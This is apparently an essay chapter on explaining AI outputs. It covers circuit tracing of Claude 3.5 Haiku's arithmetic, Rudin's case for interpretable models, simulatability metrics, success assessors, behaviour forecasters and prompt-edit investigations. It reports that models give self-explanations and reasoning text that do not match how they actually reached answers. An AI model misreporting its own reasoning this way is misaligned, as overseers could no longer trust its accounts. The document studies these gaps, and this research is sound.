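Individual units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose 30 million units are easier to interpret. They call these units features, but the word does not mean facts about a loan applicant here. For a given text, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output, removed the less important ones, and grouped the rest by hand into a diagram. To find out what the features did in arithmetic, they plotted each one's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

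For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum: features that respond to adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to features for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, much like an entry in a memorised addition table, leads to features for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

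The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. People learn this method at school, but the diagram contains no step in which the ones column passes a 1 to the tens. The researchers checked whether the model had added differently in this conversation than when given only the sum, and found the same features active.

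The method described in the model's reply gives the correct sum for any pair of numbers, so the reply is behaviourally faithful to a model that adds correctly. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because the researchers found nothing in the model that corresponds to the carried 1. It is still an excellent justification, since anybody can use it to confirm that 95 is right. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from its mechanism because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its way of doing sums developed separately as training adjusted its weights.

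The researchers tested the path for the last digit on a different text, a list of academic references. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active there, just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This change is expected if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The result is impressive because nothing in a list of references looks like an addition problem, but it does not test the rough path.

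In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a very different account of addition in three other mid-sized language models. They propose that these models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, named for its resemblance to turning the hand of a clock. Both accounts may be true, because different models may add in different ways, but several mechanisms can also fit the same evidence about one model. Either way, a correct sum is poor evidence of how a model reached it.

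### What the analysis leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The cases they published, including the addition example, are among these successes, and they say that even in these cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested how well their substitute could stand in for an 18-layer language model. The substitute's most likely next piece of text matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest cases, in which the original was at least 80% confident, and those the original got wrong, so the figure for ordinary text might be different.

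When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular text, they add correction terms that make the substitute's output exactly equal the original's, but nobody can interpret these corrections. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is no evidence that the substitute works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and check the mechanism with experiments that disturb the features. They found that the effects generally agreed with their diagrams, with some deviations.

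Removing the less important features typically makes a diagram ten times smaller, but the smaller diagram explains a fifth less of the behaviour than the full one. It can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the published versions simplify it further by grouping features.

Language models of this type use a process called attention to move information from earlier words to later ones. The method takes the pattern of attention as given, so it can trace what information moved but not why, which can hide an important step. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, the idea of an opposite seemed to influence the idea of "large" mainly by changing the pattern of attention, an effect their method could not trace.

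The account of 36 + 59 therefore falls short of the gapless chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for. That doesn't make it false. A map with blank areas can be accurate about the roads it shows, and the change from 1995 to 1998 is evidence that at least one of these roads exists. But an engineer who wanted to know when the model would add wrongly would also need to know about the blank areas. (Whether partial knowledge of this kind is useful in practice is a matter for experiments on the tools themselves.)

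Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network might depend on concepts that people cannot understand. Even with perfect tools, nobody could then turn its mechanism into a usable explanation. They call the opposite belief, that people can understand most of what matters in such a system, the principle of explanatory optimism. They say that the whole project depends on this principle, but offer no argument that it is true.

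Defenders of the mechanism view argue that researchers can recognise a correct explanation. If an account predicts the activity in every layer and survives experiments that change that activity, they say, it would be a miracle if it were far from the truth. Philosophers use the same argument to defend belief in electrons. But the argument infers truth from successful prediction, an inference that defenders of the mechanism view reject when the predictions concern outputs. They must reply that correctly predicting hundreds of internal states is much less likely to happen by accident than correctly predicting outputs.

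### Rudin's argument for simple models

Cynthia Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but her solution is to use simpler models rather than work harder to look inside complicated ones. In the title of her 2019 paper, she tells people to stop explaining black-box models, whose workings nobody can follow, when the stakes are high, and to use interpretable models instead. By "interpretable" she means that the designers made the model simple enough for people to follow from the start.

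She argues against post-hoc explanations with a dilemma that Páez quotes. If a simpler model p always matched the original model h, h would be unnecessary, and any other p is wrong about some inputs. For instance, if p agreed with h on 95% of 10,000 loan applications, p would imply the wrong decision for 500 applicants. The bank could identify those 500 people by comparing the two models and withhold the explanation from them, but then they would have no explanation.

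The dilemma concerns only outputs, so it sets a lower standard for post-hoc explanations than Craver would. Even for the 9,500 applicants on whom the models agree, p may reach the decision in a different way, just as a slide rule and a schoolchild can get the same product by different methods. If p agreed with h on every input, it would be a fine replacement for h, but it might still be a false account of how h worked. This strengthens Rudin's practical advice, because once the bank has switched to p, how h worked no longer matters to new applicants.

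The bank's two checks are an interpretable model, the kind she recommends. Such a model can be as unfair as any other, but people who want a justification at least know what the bank has to justify.

A complicated model may be necessary for finding the simple one. A bank might train a large network, study it, and discover a short rule that gives the same decisions. That is a reason to use networks in research, but it gives the bank no reason to keep using the network to decide applications.

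### No simple substitute for a language model

An obvious reply to Rudin is that large language models have no interpretable substitute. A short rule may work about as well as a network for a loan decision based on a dozen facts, but no model short enough for a person to step through can translate a contract or write a computer program. In their work on circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues used up to 10 million features to replace only part of an 18-layer model. They kept the original's attention layers, and the result still matched the original's top output only half the time on their test. The result is easier to study than the original, but it is neither simple nor an adequate replacement.

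This reply limits where people can follow Rudin's advice, but it doesn't refute the dilemma behind it. Any short account of a language model will still be wrong for some inputs. And if a lender says it has to use a language model because nothing simpler can read applicants' letters, Rudin's supporters can answer that something simpler, or a person, should make the decision instead. The reply is stronger where the task requires a language model.

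### Post-hoc explanations in science

Another reply is that post-hoc explanations, though inaccurate, still have value. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, points out that scientists routinely learn from simplified models that are strictly false. He argues that an explanation should be true within limits that its users state openly and check by experiment, a standard he calls bounded factivity.

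Oh thinks that scientists mostly want to learn about the natural phenomenon a model was trained to predict, so critics are wrong to judge an explanation by how well it matches the model. Suppose a network predicts a disease from medical data, and a feature attribution method gives one measurement a high score. Researchers can treat this as a hypothesis about the disease and test it on patients. If the hypothesis holds up, they have learned something about the disease, even if the method partly misdescribed the network. Rudin also objects that explanations of single outputs are incomplete. Oh replies that they can draw attention to unusual cases that a general summary would hide.

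He also compares networks with human experts. According to studies he cites, experts' patterns of attention often differ from the reasoning they report. People trust experts because of their record, but a record of correct answers supports trusting an expert's answers without being evidence that the explanations are correct.

His most direct answer to Rudin is that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so people who accept it have no reason in principle to reject a simplification of a network. But a bank that uses an interpretable model has to worry about only one mismatch, between the model and the applicants' actual ability to repay. A bank that explains a network with a simpler model also has to worry about a mismatch between the explanation and the network, which remains even if the bank is honest about the explanation's limits.

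Oh restricts his defence to models that help scientists make discoveries and whose workings are open to inspection. He excludes generative models, including chatbots, and explanation methods that do no better than chance. His defence is persuasive within those limits because experiments provide an independent check. If an explanation suggests that a certain protein causes a disease, an experiment can show that it doesn't. The refused applicant has no such check. An experiment on who repays loans might show that income matters, but not whether the bank's program used hers.

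## The view that understanding a system means predicting it

The refused loan applicant could test the bank's letter, without studying who repays loans, by using it to predict how the bank will treat other people. If the reason given is "Your income was too low", she would expect a neighbour with the same listed postcode and an income of 35,000 to get a loan. If the bank refuses him too, she learns that the letter was a poor guide to the bank's decisions.

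People who equate understanding a system with predicting it think an explanation is good to the extent that it helps an observer predict the system. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether reading it makes someone better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. In a stronger form of the view, people who can predict a system well enough don't need an explanation at all. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) try to predict models in this way in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, and trace the link between explaining and forecasting to a 1948 paper by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim.

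Neither form of this view requires an explanation to match the system's internal steps. Someone who can predict the bank that always carries out both checks can also predict the bank that stops at a listed postcode, so on this view they understand both equally well.

### Simulating the system

Researchers measure simulatability by giving an observer an explanation and asking them to predict the system's outputs. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the system's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

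Forward simulation suits a global explanation, such as a summary of the bank's rule, which an observer can apply to many applications. It is a bad test when the explanation is about the output that the observer has to predict. "Your income was too low" reveals that the bank refused, and so does the unfaithful letter about her three months in the job, so an observer with either letter would predict correctly every time. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because the observer already knows the original output. From the letter about her job, an observer would expect the bank to approve a woman who differed from her only in having ten years in the job, but the bank would refuse that woman.

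### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used counterfactual simulation to judge language models' explanations. In their example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

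They measure an explanation's precision by how often the model's answers match what people infer from it. Suppose a model's explanation is "all birds can fly", and a reader therefore expects it to answer "yes" when asked whether sparrows, hawks, penguins and ostriches can fly. If the model says "yes" only for sparrows and hawks, the explanation's precision on these four questions is 50%.

Generality is the variety of questions that the explanation helps with. If the model had said that eagles can fly because they are birds of prey, a reader could infer its answers about hawks and falcons but not about penguins. The model's answers would probably match the reader's expectations every time, so this explanation would be more precise but less general. Researchers need both measures because an explanation can become more precise just by implying less. For example, "eagles can fly because they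 are eagles" would never mislead a reader about penguins, but it also wouldn't help the reader predict the model's answers about other birds.

A precise explanation can be false about the world. If the model also answered that penguins and ostriches can fly, "all birds can fly" would predict its answers perfectly but still be wrong about birds, so it could not justify the model's answer about penguins.

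Chen and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on questions that require combining several facts and on reward modelling, in which a model scores answers the way people would. They found that the models' explanations had low precision, and precision did not correlate with plausibility. They concluded that training models to give explanations people approve of may not be enough to make them informative.

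### How much an explanation adds

High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, because an observer might have predicted the same outputs without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. They give a language model a question and record its answer and explanation. They then give another language model, the predictor, the question, the answer and an altered version of the question. The predictor predicts how the first model will answer the altered version, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the researchers put the altered question to the first model and check both predictions.

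The accuracy without the explanation is the no-explanation baseline. Subtracting it from the accuracy with the explanation gives the simulatability gain. A gain of nine percentage points is modest if the baseline is 50%, but it is nearly all that anyone could achieve if the baseline is 90%. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

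NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, 30 were wrong without the explanation and 21 were wrong with it, so it removed 30% of the errors. This is a net figure, as the explanation may have corrected 12 predictions and made 3 correct ones wrong. An NSG of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanation, 0 means that accuracy did not change, and a negative value means that accuracy fell.

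Defenders of mechanism object to Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 because the model didn't carry the 1. An NSG test doesn't check for this, but the account would still get little or no credit, because an observer who knows that the model adds small numbers correctly can predict its answers without any explanation. If the observer is already right every time, the denominator is zero and the NSG is undefined. If the observer is almost always right, the NSG is unstable. With a baseline of 98%, one extra correct prediction in 100 gives an NSG of 0.5, and one extra mistake gives −0.5. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the variance grows as the denominator shrinks, so a useful test needs questions that the observer often gets wrong without help.

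The result also depends on who makes the predictions. Mayne and colleagues average over five predictor models, none of them human. Their NSG therefore measures how much useful information a language model can get from an explanation, and people might get more from it or less. (They report NSGs of between 11% and 37% for 18 language models, which bears on whether such models explain themselves truthfully.)

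### Which altered inputs to use

The same explanation can look excellent or terrible depending on which altered inputs are used to test it. Suppose the bank's letter says "Your income was too low", and observers must predict its decisions on 100 altered versions of the woman's application. All of them raise her income to 35,000, and some also move her to an unlisted postcode. The bank approves only those that change both facts. An observer without the letter expects the bank to refuse every time, because it refused before, while an observer who trusts the letter expects approval every time. Which observer predicts better depends on how many of the versions also change the postcode.

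| Altered applications | Accuracy without letter | Accuracy with letter | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 change both facts, 25 change only income | 25% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 50 change both facts, 50 change only income | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 25 change both facts, 75 change only income | 75% | 25% | −2 |

The letter and the bank's rule are the same in each row. Someone who wanted to defend the letter could choose the first set without inventing any data, which is a serious weakness if the bank runs the test. An NSG means little without a description of how the altered inputs were chosen.

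Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier ways of choosing altered inputs. Many researchers changed one feature at a time, which misses cases where features interact, such as the refused applicant's. Others inserted random words or asked a language model to invent changes, which can produce unrealistic inputs. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to the records of breast cancer patients, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent.

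An altered question can also be too different from the original to be a good test of the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer must know what figure it would use for the weight of a dollar bill, as well as how it compares weights. A wrong prediction would therefore be weak evidence against the explanation.

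Their solution is to take altered inputs from real data, which keeps the alterations realistic and allows features to change together. They use seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and pair each case with another that differs in at most two features. They also make sure that the cases around each original have a mix of true outcomes.

But realistic data also preserve misleading correlations. Because branch and postcode go together in the bank's records, "The bank refuses customers of two particular branches" would help an observer predict most decisions, and would probably earn a positive NSG despite being unfaithful. Changing the branch alone would expose the mistake, but real records may contain few pairs of cases that differ only in that way. Real cases are the right test of how the system will treat actual applicants, but testing which facts affect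 the output also requires artificial ones.

### Predicting success from past results

Supporters of the stronger form ask why anyone should write an explanation for a predictor when the predictor can learn directly from the system's record. An assessor model learns this way. Developers collect questions that a system has already attempted, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the assessor to estimate the system's chance of success from a description of the question. The assessor can then estimate that chance for a new question before the system tries to answer it.

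Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built assessors for 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand that a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 to 5 or more. Their 2025 preprint of the same title gives the example of a psychology test in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved without Sally's knowledge. A question about where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

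GPT-4o rated all the questions. Five people agreed on ratings for a sample of them, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs. The ratings, plus a number for how hard it is to get the question right by guessing, give each question 19 numbers. The main assessor is a random forest that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that a particular model will answer correctly.

Zhou and colleagues judged the assessors on two measures, AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is whether the assessor's probabilities match the model's success rate, so that the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions given a 70% chance. An assessor needs to do well on both. GPT-4o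 got 71% of the questions right, so an assessor that gave 71% for every question would be well calibrated on this set but could not tell an easy question from a hard one.

They compared the main assessor with two others. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a version of the language model LLaMA that they trained to predict success from the text of the question. These are the average AUROCs from the preprint, in which the more accurate of the 15 models count for more:

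| What the assessor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings of the question | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Text of the question, read by LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The main assessor's average calibration error was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on unfamiliar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is good evidence that people can forecast a language model's successes question by question without looking inside it. The forecasts get worse under distribution shift, though, and an assessor that seems adequate on familiar tasks can become useless. The assessor that used word embeddings did slightly worse than a coin toss on unfamiliar benchmarks.

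The average also hides differences between models. For GPT-4o, the main assessor's AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection contains too few very hard questions, which leaves too few failures to learn from. All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would fail on even fewer of these questions. The method should still work for them if researchers add harder questions, but the published figures don't test this.

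Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. AUROC measures ranking, so 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

### Do the scales explain anything?

Zhou and colleagues say that their method both explains and predicts, because they also estimate each model's ability on each of the 18 scales. An ability of 4 means that the model should get about half of the questions at level 4 right. They estimate that one of the 15 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities between 4 and 5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K demands no more than 2 on any of these scales, and the model got 90.5% of them right. Questions from a set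 of hard olympiad problems demand 4 or 5 on some scales, and it got 13.3% right.

This comparison is useful to developers. If a model fails on questions that demand a lot of chemistry but little reasoning, a developer learns that it lacks knowledge of chemistry. Zhou and colleagues go further and call the explanations causal. A defender of mechanism would object that the ability scores only summarise past successes and failures. Saying that a model failed because its ability in logical reasoning was too low then comes close to saying that it failed because it usually fails on questions like this one. The explanation does add some information, because it identifies the kind of question and implies results on new ones, but it doesn't describe any step between the question and the answer.

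The table also shows that, on familiar tasks, the LLaMA assessor predicted as well as the one that used the ratings, although it gives no reason people can understand for its estimates. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the assessor with the ratings did better, which suggests that describing questions in terms people understand can make predictions more robust. But its advantage may come from its simplicity, because an assessor with only 19 inputs has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than one that reads the whole text. Training it took 4 seconds for each model on a laptop processor, while training the LLaMA assessor took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

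An assessor predicts only whether the system will succeed, not what it will say, so two very different wrong answers count as the same failure. It also needs questions with correct answers, so it can't predict how a model will resolve a moral dilemma or whether the model will follow a dangerous request. Zhou and colleagues say in their supplement that the study covers only capabilities, though they hope to extend it to safety.

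### Forecasting from a single run

Levy and colleagues instead predict how a model's answer would change if someone ran it again or removed part of its input. They study reasoning models, which write a long text before giving a final answer. This text often fails to reflect what produced the answer, so someone who reads it as an explanation may mispredict how the model will behave. Running the model dozens more times would show how its answer changes, but would take too much computation to do for every question. Levy and colleagues therefore train a second model, a behaviour forecaster, to predict the results of those extra runs from a single one.

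One forecaster predicts rerun consistency, the chance that another run on the same question will give the same answer. To create its training data, the researchers run the reasoning model 10 times on each question. If 7 runs give the answer "true", each of those 7 matches 6 of the other 9, so the forecaster should learn to output 6/9, or about 0.67, for each of them.

The other forecaster predicts how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input. To measure this sensitivity, the researchers remove one piece of the question, such as a statement or a paragraph of evidence, and run the model 10 more times. If the model gave a particular answer in 8 of the 10 original runs but in only 2 of the 10 runs without the piece, the sensitivity is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. They use only questions on which at least 70% of the original runs agree, because otherwise they could not distinguish the effect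 of removing a piece from ordinary variation between runs.

Each forecaster starts as a copy of the reasoning model, with the same weights. The researchers attach a small network that outputs the forecast, then train the copy and the network together. The forecaster never produces an explanation, and nobody has to label data by hand.

Levy and colleagues tested this on two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, with questions about mathematics, logic and claims about facts in Wikipedia (for Qwen, they left out the mathematics). They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text and made the same predictions without special training. The scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the forecasts put cases in the right order: 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for Qwen:

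| Predictor | Sensitivity to removed parts | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

The forecasters also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that Levy and colleagues estimate for the larger models. Simpler signals did much worse. The probability that Qwen assigned to its own final answer had a correlation of 0.206 with consistency, and its attention to each part of the question while answering had a correlation of only 0.016 with sensitivity. Unlike the two large models, the forecasters had learned from thousands of runs by the model in question. The method intends this, but the comparison therefore doesn't show how well a reader with similar experience would do.

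For OLMo, the correlations were 0.723 for sensitivity and 0.568 for consistency. Levy and colleagues say that removing the reasoning text from the forecaster's input hurts both tasks substantially. In their results, the correlation for consistency did fall substantially, to 0.316, but the correlation for sensitivity fell only to 0.714. The sensitivity forecaster therefore seems to rely mostly on the question and the answer. It may have learned which pieces of evidence this kind of question depends on, while getting little from what the model wrote about them.

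The forecasters did not transfer well to new kinds of question. When the researchers trained the consistency forecaster on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, the correlations were 0.242 for the Wikipedia claims, 0.118 for mathematics and 0.005 for logic. Some training on the third dataset raised them to 0.539, 0.193 and 0.438. The sensitivity forecaster did better, with correlations of 0.368 to 0.650 before the extra training and 0.641 to 0.846 after it. Levy and colleagues accept that a deployed forecaster would need training on a much broader range of tasks.

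A model can give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, so a high consistency score is no evidence that the answer is correct. An assessor could estimate whether the answer is likely to be right. The sensitivity score measures the effect of deleting part of the question, but not of rewriting it or adding something new, and an assessor would not measure those effects either.

### What to repair and what to contest

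Suppose the refused applicant learns from a predictor that the bank has a 97% chance of refusing her again. She can skip applying, but she doesn't know what to change or dispute. Similarly, an engineer who learns only that a model will probably fail on a certain problem doesn't know what the fault is. This is the main objection to the stronger form.

Defenders of this view can reply that many decisions need only a forecast. Levy and colleagues mention systems that decline to answer, flag an answer as doubtful or pass the case to a person. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending each question to the model with the best chance of answering it. A doctor with a minute to decide whether to rely on a model's output can use a reliable estimate of the chance that the output is right, but probably can't use a diagram of the model's features. The hospital can also check the estimates against what happens.

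They can also reply that the applicant can answer her questions by running other cases through a good predictor. If she enters a higher income, then an unlisted postcode, then both, accurate forecasts will show her that she has to change both. That amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice thought might be enough. A regulator could run thousands of invented applications through the predictor and notice that it forecasts refusal for the listed postcodes at every income. The regulator could then check this against the bank's own program and require the bank to justify the list.

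This reply works only if the predictor is right about altered cases. The predictor that used branch and loan size would be wrong about them, and she could not tell this from its high accuracy on past applicants. She also has to ask about the right alterations. Suppose a forecaster like Levy and colleagues' gave her the effect of removing each fact separately, and the bank's program ignored missing facts. Her income and her postcode are each enough for a refusal, so removing only one would change nothing, and the correct score for both would be zero. A perfectly accurate forecast would then suggest that neither fact mattered.

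The reply only partly succeeds for the engineer. A developer who knows which kinds of question a model fails on can decide what training examples to collect, and a tester can use a forecast that one paragraph will change the answer to decide where to look. But neither piece of information identifies the part of the network responsible. The forecaster for OLMo can't help with that either, because it is a neural network about as large as OLMo and its weights are no easier to read.

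## Why predictions are easier to check than explanations

The neural network that forecasts OLMo's behaviour gives no reasons for its forecasts, but anyone who can run OLMo can check how accurate they are by writing down a forecast, running OLMo and comparing its output with the forecast. They don't need to know why OLMo answered as it did. The output can even predate the forecast, as long as nobody used it to make the forecast.

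Someone who explains an output usually knows the output already. The bank's clerk knows that the bank refused the woman who earns 28,000, and can search her file for anything that makes a refusal sound sensible, such as her income or her three months in the job. If the bank had approved her, the clerk could probably have found support for that in the same file. To check such an explanation, someone would have to compare it with the real cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can make this comparison directly.

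### Scoring a forecast

A forecast often comes as a probability, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, measures how far the forecast was from what happened:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.9 chance that the bank will refuse the woman's neighbour, and another gives 0.6. If the bank refuses him, they score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it approves him, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster does much worse when wrong.

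Over many forecasts, forecasters who exaggerate their confidence get worse average scores. Suppose a language model gives a certain answer in 70% of its runs. Someone who always forecasts 0.7 will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always forecasts 0.9 will average 0.25, and someone who always claims to be certain of that answer will average 0.30. If the forecast is p and the true rate is q, the average is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. The second term comes from the randomness of the system.

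A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Rating explanations by their plausibility doesn't give their writers the same incentive to report what they believe.

### From an explanation to a prediction

One way to check explanations as strictly as predictions is to score what people do with them. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman says that she and her co-authors want anyone who proposes a new method to name a decision it should improve and a rule for scoring that decision. The decision might be whether a refused applicant should put effort into changing her application. They also show that an ideally rational person who already had all the facts of a case would gain nothing from the most common kind of explanation, because it only repackages those facts. Any benefit must come from helping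 ordinary people use facts they would otherwise misread.

Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme use counterfactual simulation instead. Their four-step pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automatically finds unexpected behaviour and tests explanations of it by editing prompts.

The investigation starts with the target model answering thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that someone could answer from a single response, such as whether the response contains a particular mistake. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so nobody can redefine the behaviour later to suit a favoured explanation.

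An AI agent then investigates by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses, and having a separate model answer the fixed question for each one. For the evaluation data, the agent runs roughly 10 to 15 such experiments, some meant to refute rival explanations. A judge model then scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion. The researchers average five such scores and keep investigations that average at least 8. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

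In one investigation, a prompt asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by a parameter called "max", rounds down, and adds a parameter called "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

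The agent suspected the names, because a function of "max" and "min" sounds as if it should return something between the two. If the names were responsible, calling the parameters "a" and "b" should remove the error, since the arithmetic stays the same. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses to the renamed version. These are some of the agent's other results:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
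|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

The fifth row counts against the rival explanation that the surrounding script confused the model. If it had, showing the function alone should have helped, and it didn't. The row with "upper" and "lower" also supports the agent's account, because those names suggest limits too.

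### How large a difference is enough

Some experiments give clearer results than others. Suppose a model makes an error in 24 of 30 runs on the original prompt and in 3 of 30 after an edit. If the edit had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million tries. If the counts were 18 and 15 instead, the result would be almost no evidence that the edit had an effect, because two batches of 30 runs on the same prompt would differ by three or more errors about half the time. With ten times as many runs, 180 errors against 150 would be fairly good evidence of a small effect.

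Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment they use into a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To leave a wide margin for chance, they label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they don't use results in between. The invented fall from 24 to 3 is 70 points, so that claim would be labelled true. The fall from 18 to 15 is 10 points, so that claim would be labelled false, although an effect of 10 points might be real. The researchers also have an agent carry out each edit again from a description of it, and about 90% of the claims pass this check.

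Some margin is necessary because an agent that tries 15 edits will sometimes find a difference by chance. This is more likely with smaller batches. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline on another model with 10 responses per prompt. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the smaller batch size raises the typical chance difference between two batches from about 13 percentage points to about 22.

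### Measured outcomes and written explanations

At the end of an investigation, the agent writes up what it thinks caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat this explanation as ground truth. They say in their summary for the Alignment Science Blog that the explanations are often compelling, but that language models write them and many probably leave out important details or are partly wrong. To test interpretability tools and to train models to predict their own behaviour, they instead use whether each edit changed the measured rate as the ground truth.

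The parameter-name case supports this caution. In its report, the agent listed as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to stay helpful. "Refuted" is too strong, because asking for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. The drop doesn't show that the idea was right either, since the request may just have led the model to check its arithmetic. Anyone who doubts the 43% figure can run the prompt again, though people can still disagree about what it means.

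A label's validity also doesn't depend on who proposed the edit. Karvonen and colleagues note that their labels stay valid even if a much cheaper model runs the investigation, though it may find less interesting behaviour. They found that a language model was unreliable at judging written explanations directly. The explanations often named something close to, but not quite, the factor an experiment had tested, and longer ones could score well by listing more guesses.

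A measurement can also show that a plausible reason is incomplete. Another prompt asked the model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning text mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the show was moved to the end of the list, it appeared in only 4 of 30 responses. Its popularity may have helped, but if that were the only reason, moving the show would not have changed the result.

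The measurements still require judgement. In the parameter-name case, a response counts as a "no" if it gives the correct range or doesn't summarise the range at all, so an edit that made Gemma stop mentioning ranges would appear to fix the error. Reading some of the responses would reveal this, and is much easier than establishing what caused them.

### Behaviour too rare to see

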